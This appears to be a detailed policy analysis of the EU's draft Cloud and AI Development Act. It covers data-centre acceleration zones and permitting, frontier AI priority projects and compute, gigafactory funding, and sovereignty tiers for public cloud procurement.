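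Finally, the Board pointed out that the assurance levels rely on the EU's delayed cybersecurity certificate for cloud services, which ENISA has been working on since 2019. Officials answered that the technical work was done and that the certificate should be ready before CADA, whose measures they expected to take effect in early 2029. Their economic model starts in 2027, so its ten-year totals include two years before the measures are expected to take effect.

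## Faster permits: acceleration zones and strategic projects

The Commission's main measures for building data centres faster are acceleration zones, which have shorter permit procedures (Articles 10 to 13 of the draft), and strategic projects (Article 14).

Other governments have taken similar steps. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment Report* (2026), a US executive order set up fast-track procedures for data centres, lowered environmental protections and opened federal land to developers. The UK proposed "AI Growth Zones" in July 2025. The EU's proposed Industrial Accelerator Act would speed up permits for factories but does not cover data centres.

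### Designating a zone

Any member state where companies are adding data centre capacity would have to designate at least one acceleration zone within six months of the law entering into force. The draft sets no minimum size for a zone and no limit on how many a country may have. The Commission would not have to approve the choice of zones.

Governments must consider eight factors when they choose a site. The most important for a developer is electricity, which covers present and future grid capacity and the scope for storing or generating clean power on site. Governments must also consider the site's size, network connections, potential users of its waste heat, its environmental impact and the steps taken to speed up permits. They should prefer previously developed land. The last factor is whether the zone could help telecoms companies retire their copper networks, which has little to do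 with a shortage of compute.

A duty to "consider" grid capacity is weak, because a government could find that an area has almost none to spare and still designate it because the land is cheap or the region needs investment. The European Commission writes in the preamble that member states should analyse the energy needs of every zone so that grid companies can build lines in advance, but Article 10 requires this analysis only "where appropriate". The European Economic and Social Committee wants a firmer rule, giving grid operators six months to tell an applicant how much connection capacity is available.

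Article 11 requires governments to allocate land and other resources inside a zone on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and to prevent companies from reserving them speculatively. If governments set sustainability requirements, they must use the indicators that operators already report under EU energy-efficiency rules. Developers would then face the same measurements in every EU country, though each country could still choose its own thresholds. The law firm Arthur Cox advises developers to compare their designs with the EU framework now and to look for users of their waste heat.

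### The single information point

Once a zone exists, a developer with a project there could ask a single information point for help with every authorisation it needs, throughout the project's life. This office could coordinate building permits, environmental assessments, water and heat authorisations, and grid connection applications. It would also help the developer judge whether the data centre might qualify as a strategic project. Governments could give the job to the offices that already assist companies building broadband networks.

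The office would give data centre developers a single adviser but would not issue permits, so they might still need decisions from several authorities. Its role "may include" coordination, so support could range from a team that follows up with other authorities to little more than a website, depending on the country. The Industrial Accelerator Act goes further for factories, with one digital procedure for the entire permit process.

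The European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), whose members include European and international operators, supports both the zones and the information points. In its 5 June statement, EUDCA (2026) said zones with access to key resources would address one of the main barriers to construction. It also suggested that governments set up expert taskforces to streamline permitting.

### Permits and environmental assessment

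The largest change is in Article 13. The government would complete the necessary planning and environmental assessments for each zone as a whole, then issue an "aggregated baseline permit" that authorises data centres there. A developer would need further permits only for activities that this permit does not cover.

It is unclear how many permits that would leave. Article 13 excludes "installation-specific permits" from the baseline permit but does not define them, while the preamble excludes only grid connection permits. If a building permit counts as installation-specific, developers would still have to do much of their current paperwork. A large site would probably also need its own emissions permit for backup generators, since EU law requires one for combustion plants with a fuel input of 50 MW or more.

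The draft would limit the permit procedure for a data centre in a zone to 12 months. The period starts when the developer submits a "comprehensive application". The draft doesn't define this term either, so an authority could delay the start by asking for more documents. The developer would not get automatic approval if the authority missed the deadline, and Articles 10 to 14 don't limit how long court appeals can take. EUDCA asked for clearer timelines for each phase of permitting, which would at least show a developer early whether an application was falling behind.

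The only permit deadline in these articles is twelve months. The draft sets no deadline for the baseline permit, which requires most of the preparation, so a government could designate a zone within the required six months and still spend years assessing it. A developer could therefore wait well beyond 18 months after the law enters into force, the total of the two time limits, to get its permits.

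EU law does not require an environmental impact assessment for data centres as such, but member states often do. CADA would give every data centre in a zone access to a "toolbox" of faster procedures from a separate regulation on environmental assessments. Parliament and the Council had not adopted it when the European Commission drafted CADA, so the time saved depends partly on another negotiation. The Commission justifies the special treatment by arguing that data centres help to integrate clean energy and make the EU more resilient, but a developer would not have to show that its own data centre does either.

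CADA would also save less time in countries that already have fast-track routes for data centres. The law firm Slaughter and May's guide *Power and place* describes how several European governments have introduced such routes while tightening the obligations that projects must meet. Developers there would still need time to design data centres that meet the stricter obligations.

### A 100 MW data centre under both procedures

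The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, says permitting often takes more than 48 months. This figure is better read as describing slow projects, because CFG campaigns for faster procedures and does not present it as an average. CFG's proposed "special compute zones" would cut the time to 180 days, about half of what the Commission proposes.

Suppose a developer plans a 100 MW data centre in a country without a fast-track route. The table compares the steps today with those in an acceleration zone whose baseline permit is ready.

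| Step | Today | In an acceleration zone | Effect of the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-use planning | The developer may need the local plan changed | The government settles the question for the whole zone | Removes most of the delay |
| Environmental assessment | National law often requires one for the project | The government assesses the zone first, and faster rules apply to the project | Reduces the delay |
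| Remaining permits | The developer applies to several authorities | Authorities have 12 months to decide | Limits the delay |
| Grid connection | The developer joins the grid operator's queue | The developer joins the same queue, with help from the information point | Leaves most of the delay |
| Construction | Two to three years | Two to three years | None |
| Court appeals | National rules apply | National rules apply | None |

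In a hypothetical case, permits take four years today and one year in the zone, and construction takes two and a half years. If the developer applies for its permits and its grid connection on the same day, the opening date depends on whichever takes longer.

| Wait for the grid | Opens today after | Opens in a zone after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6.5 years | 3.5 years | 3 years |
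| 5 years | 6.5 years | 5 years | 1.5 years |
| 7 years | 7 years | 7 years | None |

Seven years is at the lower end of Ember's estimate for the largest hubs, so a zone near Frankfurt or Dublin might save this developer no time. A zone in a region with spare grid capacity would nearly halve the time. The choice of location under Article 10 therefore matters more than the 12-month limit, though the draft is much stricter about the limit. Faster permits could still help in a congested area if the grid operator prioritizes projects that are ready to build. They would do little where new connections have stopped altogether, as in Denmark, according to The Next Web's *EU tells Big Tech to align AI data centres with climate goals*.

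The first results would also come late. If the law entered into force at the start of 2028, governments would have until July to designate zones. A developer that applied then and waited the full 12 months for a permit would open its data centre around the start of 2032, leaving little time to meet the Commission's tripling target.

### Naming a project strategic

CADA uses "strategic project" in two senses. Every data centre in an acceleration zone would count as strategic for environmental assessments. Under Article 14, the Commission could also give the title to projects that it selects through open calls, and these would not have to be in a zone. A project would have to meet at least two of five criteria:

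- It directly supports essential public services, such as healthcare, education or public safety.
- It is highly sustainable or innovative.
- It helps to keep the electricity grid stable, for example by including large clean energy and storage facilities.
- It supports the use of chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU.
- It relieves a major shortage of compute in an area that the Commission has identified, and contributes significantly to the local economy.

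The status would last for the project's predicted lifetime, but the Commission could withdraw it if the project stopped meeting the criteria or the application had contained incorrect information.

In the preamble, the Commission writes that member states may support strategic projects within the limits of state aid rules and that EU programmes should support them too. EUDCA considers access to such funding a key factor. Article 14 itself provides neither money nor faster permits. A strategic project outside an acceleration zone would not get the 12-month limit, so a developer in a region with no zone could win the Commission's backing and still wait years for permits.

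### Who would build in the zones

Nothing in Articles 10 to 14 would stop Amazon, Microsoft or Google from building in an acceleration zone. The rule on non-discriminatory terms would probably make it hard for a government to reserve a zone for European companies. The ban on speculative reservation would give smaller companies some protection, but it would not apply to a hyperscaler that intended to fill a large site.

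The criteria for strategic projects do not mention ownership either. An American company could qualify with an efficient data centre that has a large battery and a solar farm. It could also qualify by combining efficient cooling with some European-made servers, since the draft does not specify how many it would need. A European provider with an ordinary building in Paris might not qualify. The closest thing to a restriction is in the preamble, where the European Commission writes that strategic projects should address a market failure without crowding out private finance. A hyperscaler with billions to invest might struggle to show that its project addresses a market failure, but the Commission did not include this test among the five criteria.

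The current market suggests that American companies would take up much of the opportunity. Michael Winterson, the secretary general of EUDCA, said that "by far the largest share" of investment in European data centres comes from American players, according to Techzine's *Europe's data center market booms*. He also said that European companies, such as the operator nLighten, were attracting more European money. The Dutch research group SOMO, which is critical of the expansion, found that planned data centres also rely heavily on demand from American technology companies. SOMO argued in *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* that operators prioritise the largest cloud providers, whatever policymakers say about autonomy. A European owner may therefore build a data centre and rent most of it to an American company.

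Large technology companies also wanted this part of the law. In July 2025, CCIA Europe (2025), whose members include Amazon and Google, made faster permitting and more suitable zoning rules the first two of its 12 recommendations to the Commission. The association later called CADA's public purchasing rules discriminatory. These positions are consistent because the permit rules would help its members build in Europe, while the purchasing rules would restrict whom they could sell to.

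The zones could therefore give European businesses more computing power but also make Europe more dependent on American companies. Wade (2026), in *Ireland is Helping Shape a Data Center Boom*, saw this as the law's main danger while Ireland, which hosts many American technology companies, chairs the Council negotiations.

### The warning of a two-speed system

Connect Europe (2026), the telecoms operators' association, supports faster permits but warned in November that limiting them to zones could create "a two-speed deployment framework". A useful project outside a zone would still go through the old procedure. Inside the zones, a few large companies could secure land, power and money faster than smaller ones, and so strengthen their market position.

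Connect Europe wants the simpler procedures to apply to all data centres and edge sites across the EU. Its members would benefit because they own telephone exchanges they could turn into small computing sites. These would suit the few uses that need a computer close by but could not replace large data centres.

Parliament and the Council could extend the 12-month limit and the information point to projects outside the acceleration zones, because neither depends on a prior assessment of the area. They could not do the same with the baseline permit, since a government can issue one only for an area it has already assessed, and it could not assess the whole country in advance. Extending the 12-month limit would require authorities to have enough staff to meet the deadline everywhere. Otherwise, the extension might slow down projects in the zones.

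Governments could also narrow the divide under the present draft by designating several zones, including smaller ones. Connect Europe asked for confirmation that the zones would cover the renovation of existing data centres. The preamble mentions expansion and modernisation, but the articles mostly refer to "deployment", so a clearer definition would help.

### Local opposition

A faster procedure can still fail if local residents oppose the site. In March, before the Commission published the draft, Pollet (2026) reported in *The EU wants to build thousands more data centers* that public opinion was already an obstacle to the Commission's plans. In early November, thousands of people marched in Dublin for a moratorium on large new data centres, and Wade reported protests in Helsinki, Amsterdam, Paris and Zaragoza as part of the same campaign.

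Higher electricity bills are one reason for the opposition. Beyond Fossil Fuels and Friends of the Earth Ireland, which both campaign against data centre expansion, estimated that data centres added €715 million to Irish household bills between 2015 and 2023, according to The Next Web. That is about €360 per household, or €40 a year, but even a modest increase can cause resentment when most of the benefits go elsewhere.

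Salvatore d'Ambrosio argued that Europe could avoid an American-style backlash if Parliament and the Council amended CADA to give towns a voice, a share of the benefits and commitments they can enforce. In its summary of his article, AI Policy Bulletin (2026) reported that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The figure combines cancelled projects with ones that may still open, and it is impossible to tell how often opponents succeed without the total number of projects. But it does show that they can hold up very large investments, averaging about $1.7 billion per project, even in a country whose government is trying to speed up construction.

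The Commission's draft gives towns a limited role. Governments would have to involve local authorities when they designate a zone, but Article 10 does not mention residents. The article on information points does mention the public, but the stated purpose of informing people is to increase their acceptance of the project.

The baseline permit would also change when people can object. Today, residents can often comment on a particular building whose owner and expected water use are known. In a zone, the government would settle many of the issues they might raise before any developer had applied. EU law generally requires authorities to consult the public when they assess such plans. Under Article 13, however, the government only has to carry out the assessment before it issues the baseline permit, and it may already have designated the zone by then.

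Residents may also lack the information they need. Tech Policy Press' *The case for a temporary moratorium on large data centers in Europe* objected that the EU treats data about individual data centres as confidential, so citizens and journalists cannot get it through freedom of information requests. The article said that combining this secrecy with compulsory zones breaches basic democratic principles. This criticism goes too far when applied to the zones themselves, since elected governments would choose them, but a town can hardly negotiate over water or power without knowing how much similar sites use.

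The additional consultation d'Ambrosio proposes would take time, but it could save time overall if it prevented lawsuits, which the 12-month limit does not cover. Sharing the benefits need not delay a project. A government could, for example, require developers to supply heat to the town or limit their water use as a condition of the baseline permit. Such conditions would bind every developer in the zone, and developers would know the cost before they applied.

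### Proposed amendments

Parliament's co-rapporteurs have taken up some of these concerns. According to Cattan, their draft report follows the principle of "participation before designation", so people would have their say before a government chose a zone. The co-rapporteurs also want host communities to share in the benefits and the public to get more information about environmental effects. A related change to Article 7 would require national strategies to take account of verified grid capacity and local water supplies. This would address the main weakness of Article 10 if governments then used the strategies to choose their zones.

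Public participation falls short of what many Europeans say they want. In a YouGov poll in six EU countries and the UK, between 74% and 87% of respondents in each country said local communities should get a vote on whether data centres are built. But the campaign group People vs Big Tech commissioned the poll, and people have little reason to turn down a vote when asked in general terms, so the results are weak evidence of how many would reject a particular project.

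The European Economic and Social Committee wants governments to assess a zone's effects on health, employment, energy and water before designating it. Residents would be better informed, but six months would rarely be enough for both a thorough assessment and a serious consultation. If Parliament adopted either idea, it would probably have to extend the deadline or accept that some governments would miss it.

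On ownership, the co-rapporteurs want European companies to have effective access to land and infrastructure, which would help them compete for sites. Connect Europe goes further and wants criteria in Article 14 that reward European control and a greater diversity of providers, which would influence which projects receive public support. Neither proposal would keep American companies out of the zones. Governments in the Council may see this differently, since some compete for American investment, but the Council had not published its amendments by early December.

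## Public money and support for European AI models

Companies of any nationality can use the permit rules, but Articles 3 to 9 of the draft are aimed at European AI developers, who need computing time, research partners and customers. These articles contain few firm promises, and most of the money would have to come from other EU programmes, national governments and private investors.

### The Leadership Initiatives and their grand challenges

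The Commission would organise its support through two programmes, the Cloud Leadership Initiative and the AI Leadership Initiative. They would share eight objectives:

- energy-efficient data centres
- European cloud software and servers
- frontier AI
- AI for robots, drones and self-driving vehicles
- AI for industry
- platforms for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence
- AI for public services
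- wider use of AI and of European cloud services

Article 4 is much more specific about data centres than about frontier AI. For data centres, it mentions cooling, energy storage, quantum computing and small nuclear reactors. Its only sentence on frontier AI directs the programmes to support "pioneering projects" that develop advanced models as strategic assets, for example in cybersecurity. The Commission and national governments would still have to decide how large a model to aim for, who should own it and whether its developer must publish it.

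They would pursue the objectives through "grand challenges", large projects that involve several industries. Annex I lists the challenges, and the Commission could change the list by delegated act, which Parliament and the Council can block but not amend. This would let the Commission respond quickly to new technology, but it would also give the Commission control over much of the research agenda.

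Under Article 6, the programmes "may be supported" by Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and by the Digital Europe Programme. The article guarantees them no minimum sum, so a grand challenge could exist in law and receive very little money.

### Centres for AI and national strategies

Every member state would have to set up Experience and Acceleration Centres for AI, based on its existing innovation hubs. A centre might help a machine-tool maker adapt an existing model to detect faults, or train a town council's staff to use AI. A centre that lacked the skills or computing power could turn to one in another region. The centres would also put organisations in touch with European providers, which could bring those providers some business, although Article 5 would not stop a customer from choosing a non-European provider such as Microsoft.

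The national cloud and AI strategies would cover the use of AI, data centres, computing infrastructure and access to data. Governments would follow an "AI first" principle, under which organisations should consider AI and its risks when they review how they work. Governments would have to reassess their strategies at least every three years.

Article 7 requires "measures to invest" in AI factories, gigafactories and quantum computers, but sets no minimum amount. According to the preamble, a government whose existing strategy meets the law's objectives would not need a new one. Some governments could therefore comply without spending more.

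### Who could run a frontier AI priority project

CADA defines frontier AI as models, or systems built on them, that can do a wide variety of tasks and "approach, reach or exceed the current state of the art". The Commission would invite developers to apply and could recognise a project that meets three criteria:

- It is a pioneering project that supports and scales up frontier AI.
- A European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal body that governments set up to run a shared digital project, carries it out. Another organisation eligible for EU funding may do so instead. At least three member states must take part in either case.
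- The participating states pool computing time and other resources for it.

The French AI developer Mistral could not qualify alone, although as a company based in the EU it would normally be eligible for EU funding. It would need, for example, France and two other governments to contribute computing time. The preamble is stricter than Article 8 and calls for a legal structure "capable of representing a meaningful share of the Union's interest", which a company with private shareholders might struggle to show.

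A partnership therefore looks more likely. Governments could provide the legal body and the computers, and Mistral could provide engineers and experience. The partners would need to agree who owns the finished model, because Article 8 does not settle that. If Mistral owned it, three governments would have helped one company compete with its European rivals. If the model were open to everyone, Mistral would have less reason to contribute its best techniques.

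Article 8 does not require European ownership either. Some EU programmes fund local subsidiaries of foreign companies, so an American developer's European branch might be eligible. It would still have to persuade three governments to give it scarce computing time, which seems unlikely.

### What the promise of compute is worth

Article 9 would give recognised projects computing time. The EU would have to contribute at least as much time as the participating states, if its share of time on European supercomputers allowed it. For industrial AI, robotics and public-sector projects, the EU and governments would only have to "endeavour" to provide enough time.

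These supercomputers belong to a network run by the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. The most powerful is JUPITER in Germany, which is among the world's top ten, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). It has about 24,000 AI chips. If they all ran for a year, they would provide:

24,000 chips × 8,760 hours = 210 million chip-hours

If three governments gave a project 5% of that time and the EU matched it, the project would have 21 million chip-hours a year. Meta reported using about 31 million to train the largest model in its Llama 3.1 series, released in 2024, so a similar training run would take the European project about a year and a half. Frontier developers have since moved to much larger runs.

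A serious attempt at frontier AI would therefore need most of a machine like JUPITER, which other researchers also use. The preamble protects projects that already have time on the network. A second machine of this class, Alice Recoque, will ease the shortage when it arrives in 2027, but the gigafactories would ease it much more. EuroHPC will buy computing time from them, and the EU could probably use its share to support priority projects.

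Articles 8 and 9 offer computing time but no money for salaries or data. A developer would have to find that money elsewhere, perhaps through a grant from the Leadership Initiatives.

### CADA's own budget

In the financial statement attached to the draft, the European Commission estimates that it would need 25 full-time staff to carry out its tasks under the law, 15 from existing posts and 10 additional. Their work would include managing research projects, advising governments on acceleration zones, supervising the yearly study of computing capacity and running the joint purchasing of cloud services.

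The statement covers 2028 to 2034, when the EU budget would provide €34.6 million, including €25.2 million for staff. Another €54.3 million would come from fees paid by public bodies that buy cloud services through the Commission or share spare capacity in the EuroCloud Federation. Fees would cover 61% of the €88.9 million total if as many public bodies use these services as officials expect.

The fees would not pay for European AI models. The €34.6 million is less than €5 million a year and mostly covers administration, so it is a poor measure of what the Leadership Initiatives might spend. Officials write that CADA would "primarily provide a new legal framework" and rely on other programmes for finance. They expect research money to come from the EU's next research programme and a proposed European Competitiveness Fund.

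### InvestAI and the AI factories

The largest figure comes from InvestAI, which Ursula von der Leyen announced at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The plan was to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories (Stieffatre, *European Commission announces €200 billion AI investment initiative*). This sum is separate from the €200 billion that the Commission hopes will be invested in data centres by 2036.

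At most a quarter of the InvestAI total was public money. Von der Leyen included €150 billion that companies and investors had already pledged through the EU AI Champions Initiative, and said the EU would add €50 billion. The Commission planned to take the first public contributions from existing programmes, so some of the €50 billion was not new money either.

The AI factories have firmer funding. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan puts their budget at €10 billion for 2021 to 2027, shared between the EU and national governments. The factories give start-ups and small firms free support and access to EuroHPC's supercomputers. Several of these machines were already running before CADA, so they are better evidence than anything in the draft law that the public sector is building computing capacity.

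### The gigafactory call

In September 2025 von der Leyen told Parliament, "We are massively investing in European AI Gigafactories." The EU did not adopt the legal framework for funding them until early 2026, and EuroHPC opened bidding on 30 July. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reported that 18 member states had signed up.

EuroHPC wants up to seven gigafactories. Four would have at least 75,000 AI chips each and three at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). If each chip needed about 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, all seven would draw about 1.2 GW with the minimum of 600,000 chips. That is about 5% of the extra capacity needed to triple the EU's total, but almost as much as all its AI-ready capacity in 2025.

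Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the new sites would more than double the EU's AI compute, but that the chips would still come from America.

#### A promise to buy computing time

The headline budget is €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and national governments and €20 billion from private investors. The public share is a commitment to buy computing time once the computers work, not a grant or a stake in the companies. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU chose this over contributing directly to the cost of the computers.

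The EU may commit up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and the participating governments must at least match its contribution. For infrastructure costing €4 billion, the sums would be:

€4 billion × 17% = €680 million from the EU

€680 million × 2 = €1.36 billion with equal national funding

The companies would have to raise the whole construction cost upfront, but could show lenders that they had a reliable customer for about a third of it. Public authorities would get computing time for researchers, small firms and perhaps frontier AI projects. But computing usually gets cheaper as chips improve, so a long fixed-price contract could leave them with an expensive deal.

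The EU has so far committed only about €1 billion to AI gigafactories, and its other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. Divided equally among seven sites, the €1 billion comes to €143 million each, or €286 million with equal national contributions. The Commission estimates that a gigafactory costs at least €4–5 billion, so this firm public commitment would cover roughly 6% of the cost. Companies can lower the initial cost by building in stages, but they cannot yet count on public customers for the expansion.

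#### Delays in the bidding

Bids for the AI gigafactories were originally due on 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often submit large bids just before a deadline, and the original deadline was still three weeks away.

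On 5 November EuroHPC delayed the call a second time, moving the deadline for the first of its two lots to 4 February 2027 and keeping the December date for the second. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says member states needed time to finish their budget procedures and commit money. The wait for public money was therefore delaying a project that was meant to attract private investors.

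The schedule is now very tight. The Commission wanted the sites to operate by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). EuroHPC allows 18 months between selection and opening, and even if it chose the winners of the first lot on the day bidding closed, that period would end in August 2028.

Companies are still interested in building AI gigafactories. In November, Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton announced a joint bid (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). They want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden and run them as one gigafactory. Spreading the chips out makes it easier to find enough electricity, but training a single model across distant sites is harder than training it in one place.

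#### American customers

A gigafactory also needs customers for the capacity that public authorities do not buy. The tender allows hyperscalers to be anchor customers, meaning large buyers whose contracts make a project viable. Open Future found that the services hyperscalers provide from a gigafactory may be exempt from the gigafactory's overall sovereignty conditions. A bidder that relies on a few large customers at first must explain how and when it will find more users in Europe.

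This makes financial sense, since a half-empty gigafactory would lose money quickly. But Amazon or Microsoft could end up renting much of a site that the EU had supported to reduce its dependence on them. Open Future also questioned whether European developers will need such large facilities. Companies that adapt existing models for hospitals or factories may get more from smaller computers and better data.

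### What the EU has committed and what it hopes for

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. It included a European Competitiveness Fund with €51.5 billion for digital technology, or about €7.4 billion a year. Only part of this money would go to AI, because it would also fund chips, telecoms networks and other technologies. National governments must agree on the budget unanimously and Parliament must consent, so the final amount could be lower.

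The next table separates the main sums by how certain they are.

| Status | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Spent or budgeted | AI factories and their supercomputers, 2021–2027 | €10 billion, EU and national |
| Committed | First EU purchases from gigafactories | About €1 billion |
| Required but not fully committed | Matching national purchases | At least €1 billion |
| Proposed | Later EU purchases from gigafactories | €4 billion |
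| Proposed | Digital technology in the next EU budget | €51.5 billion |
| Proposed | Administration of CADA, 2028–2034 | €35 million, plus €54 million in fees |
| Hoped for | Private investment in gigafactories | €20 billion |
| Hoped for | InvestAI as a whole | €200 billion |

The rows cannot be added up because some overlap. For example, the InvestAI total includes gigafactories, and the €4 billion for later purchases would probably come out of the €51.5 billion. The EU has not paid for any gigafactory computing time yet, because no gigafactory is running.

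### American and Chinese spending

American companies spend far more. In early 2026 Amazon told investors it planned about $200 billion in capital spending for the year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. Together that is at least $490 billion, or €430 billion at the exchange rate in the Associated Press's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

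The three companies would spend the gigafactories' €10 billion of public money in a little over eight days, and the €1 billion the EU has firmly committed in less than one. Their totals include things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some of the money goes to data centres in Europe. But the totals leave out Microsoft and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, so the comparison does not exaggerate the American lead by much, if at all.

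Chinese state support is a better comparison for public money, though it is harder to measure. In 2025 Bank of America estimated that China would invest up to $98 billion in AI that year, including up to $56 billion from the government. The government's share, about €49 billion, is nearly five times what the EU and its member states plan to spend on gigafactories over several years. The real gap in public support is probably smaller, because the estimate is an upper limit and covers more than large computing sites, and European governments also have their own AI programmes.

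In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, invested €1.3 billion in Mistral. That is more than the EU has firmly committed to all seven gigafactories.

### Industrial policy without a budget

These figures support the objection that the EU has announced an industrial policy without a matching budget. CADA would oblige governments to write strategies and set up centres, but it would not guarantee money for any European model. The European Economic and Social Committee's demand for secured financing addresses this weakness. Companies now planning a gigafactory must guess how much computing time public authorities will buy after 2027.

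The Commission's defenders can reply that the EU could never match American spending from its budget. Its entire 2026 budget, including farm subsidies and aid to poorer regions, is about €190 billion, less than half of what the three American companies planned to invest. Public money would have more effect if it persuaded private investors to build. Faster permits cost little, and a promise to buy computing time can make a project easier to finance.

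This reply is convincing for ordinary data centres, because companies already want to build them and are waiting for permits and grid connections. A subsidy might only pay investors to do what they would have done anyway.

The argument is less convincing for gigafactories. The plan relies on €10 billion of public money attracting €20 billion of private money, or €2 of private money for every public euro. If the public commitment stayed at €2 billion and the total cost at €30 billion, investors would have to put in €14 for every public euro. They might do so if American hyperscalers signed long contracts, but the project would then depend more on those companies' demand than on European policy.

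Companies that develop frontier models need chips, engineers and several years of funding before they know whether a model will sell. Permits are a minor obstacle by comparison. Free computing time would lower these companies' costs, but investors would still want to see customers. Public bodies could be among the first customers if governments were willing to choose a European model over a better-known American one.

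## Public purchasing as a tool to build a European cloud industry

The European Commission expects public bodies to buy about €45 billion of cloud services in 2030. Title IV of the draft would use this spending to help European suppliers, mainly by reserving the most sensitive work for providers under EU control. It would also give bidders credit for using European technology.

Cloud companies would gain more from these rules than AI developers would. The preamble treats an AI system that customers use over a network as a cloud service, but this covers only the system's delivery, not the system itself or the underlying model. A European company could therefore probably run an American model on its own servers and offer it to a ministry at a high assurance level. A developer such as Mistral would have to rely on the credit for European technology.

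### The four assurance levels

Annex II lists the criteria for each level, and a service must also meet the criteria for every lower level. Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* summarises the main requirements, and the table combines them with the checks in the draft.

| Level | Main requirement | Who checks | Could an American-controlled provider qualify? |
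|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU | The provider, then usually a national authority | Yes |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries | An outside auditor, then a national authority | Yes, with suitable safeguards |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and staff | An outside auditor, then a national authority | Only if the Commission recognised the United States as a trusted country |
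| 4 | Full control of the supply chain, with no foreign interference | An outside auditor, then a national authority | No |

The difference between levels 2 and 3 matters most to European suppliers. Zuzanna Warso of Open Future and Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, point out that level 2 leaves room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements involving the American hyperscalers. Yet the European Commission writes in the preamble that the special versions these companies sell in Europe do not solve the problem of foreign laws or possible disruption. Level 2 may therefore accept services that the Commission itself considers exposed to these risks.

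Warso and Irion found that, for level 4, Annex II assesses dependence on foreign software but expressly excludes hardware. Grosswald reports that level 4 would effectively require hardware made in the EU, but Warso and Irion's reading is more reliable because they analysed Title IV in detail. It also fits the market better, since almost no one could reach level 4 if foreign chips were barred.

The Commission would have to review the criteria at least every 18 months and could change them by delegated act. This would let it respond quickly to new risks, but a provider might spend millions to reach level 3, only for the requirements to change before it recovered the money.

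### Audits and penalties

For level 1, a provider would assess its own service, publish a statement of conformity and send the evidence to the authority in its home country. A small or medium-sized provider's statement would be valid throughout the EU without that authority's approval.

For the other levels, the provider would hire an independent auditor and have the result reviewed every year. The home authority would have 60 days to examine the evidence, and authorities elsewhere would have another 60 days to object. If they could not agree, the Commission would decide. An undisputed application would therefore take about four months after the audit. The Commission would list recognised services in a public database.

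Providers would pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The draft limits this risk by banning fees that depend on the result and most other business between auditor and provider. It also excludes any auditor that has audited the provider under these rules in the previous ten years. Read literally, this would allow an auditor only one full audit per provider in a decade. The Digital Services Act allows the same auditor for up to ten consecutive years, and the drafters may have meant to copy that rule. The difference could matter because few qualified auditors are available.

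Governments would set the penalties for providers that break the rules. The draft requires these to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and lists factors they must consider, such as the seriousness of the breach, earlier breaches and the provider's turnover in the EU. But it sets no maximum fine, unlike the GDPR, which allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Customers could also claim compensation. Losing recognition might harm a company that depends on government contracts more than a fine would.

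Only the authority in the provider's home country could enforce these rules. Microsoft and Google run much of their European business from Ireland, so the Irish authority would probably supervise them. Authorities in other countries could ask it to investigate, and it would have to answer within two months, but they could not impose fines themselves. The GDPR has a similar system, which critics have long said slows enforcement against large technology companies.

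### The stalled cloud certificate

The assurance levels are partly meant to get around the deadlock over sovereignty in ENISA's cloud certificate, the European Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS). The European Commission concluded that cybersecurity and sovereignty need separate rules. The certificate would cover technical security, and CADA would cover who controls the service.

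This would allow work on the certificate to resume, but governments still disagree about sovereignty and must now settle that disagreement in CADA. This may be easier because the draft lets each government decide, within limits, which of its activities need level 3 or 4. A country that trusts American providers could require those levels for only a few activities.

The Commission wants to use the delayed certificate to show that an audited service is secure. If ENISA has not finished it when the rules take effect, auditors will need other evidence, and different auditors may accept different standards.

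### How a trusted country could qualify

Under Article 18, the Commission could allow providers from a particular non-EU country to apply for level 3. The country would have to meet all of these conditions:

- The EU has formally decided that the country protects personal data adequately.
- Its authorities cannot use their control over a provider to obtain non-personal data in ways that conflict with the EU's Data Act.
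- It cannot force a provider to cut off or degrade a service, or to apply sanctions that are not legitimate under EU or national law.
- It does not restrict providers from supplying the latest technology.
- Its cloud market is open to European providers.
- European providers have equivalent access to its public contracts.

The United States would fail the test under its current laws, because it can demand data from American companies and make them apply its sanctions. In Peters's launch-day statement, CCIA called the test an "impossible standard" and said that neither the EU nor any major technology-producing country meets it.

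CCIA has a point, since most such countries impose sanctions and control exports of sensitive technology. But the Commission could accept sanctions that are legitimate under EU law, which would help countries whose foreign policy is close to the EU's. The Commission discussed its plans with Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom while preparing the draft. All three are plausible candidates, although each would have to show that its surveillance laws met the conditions.

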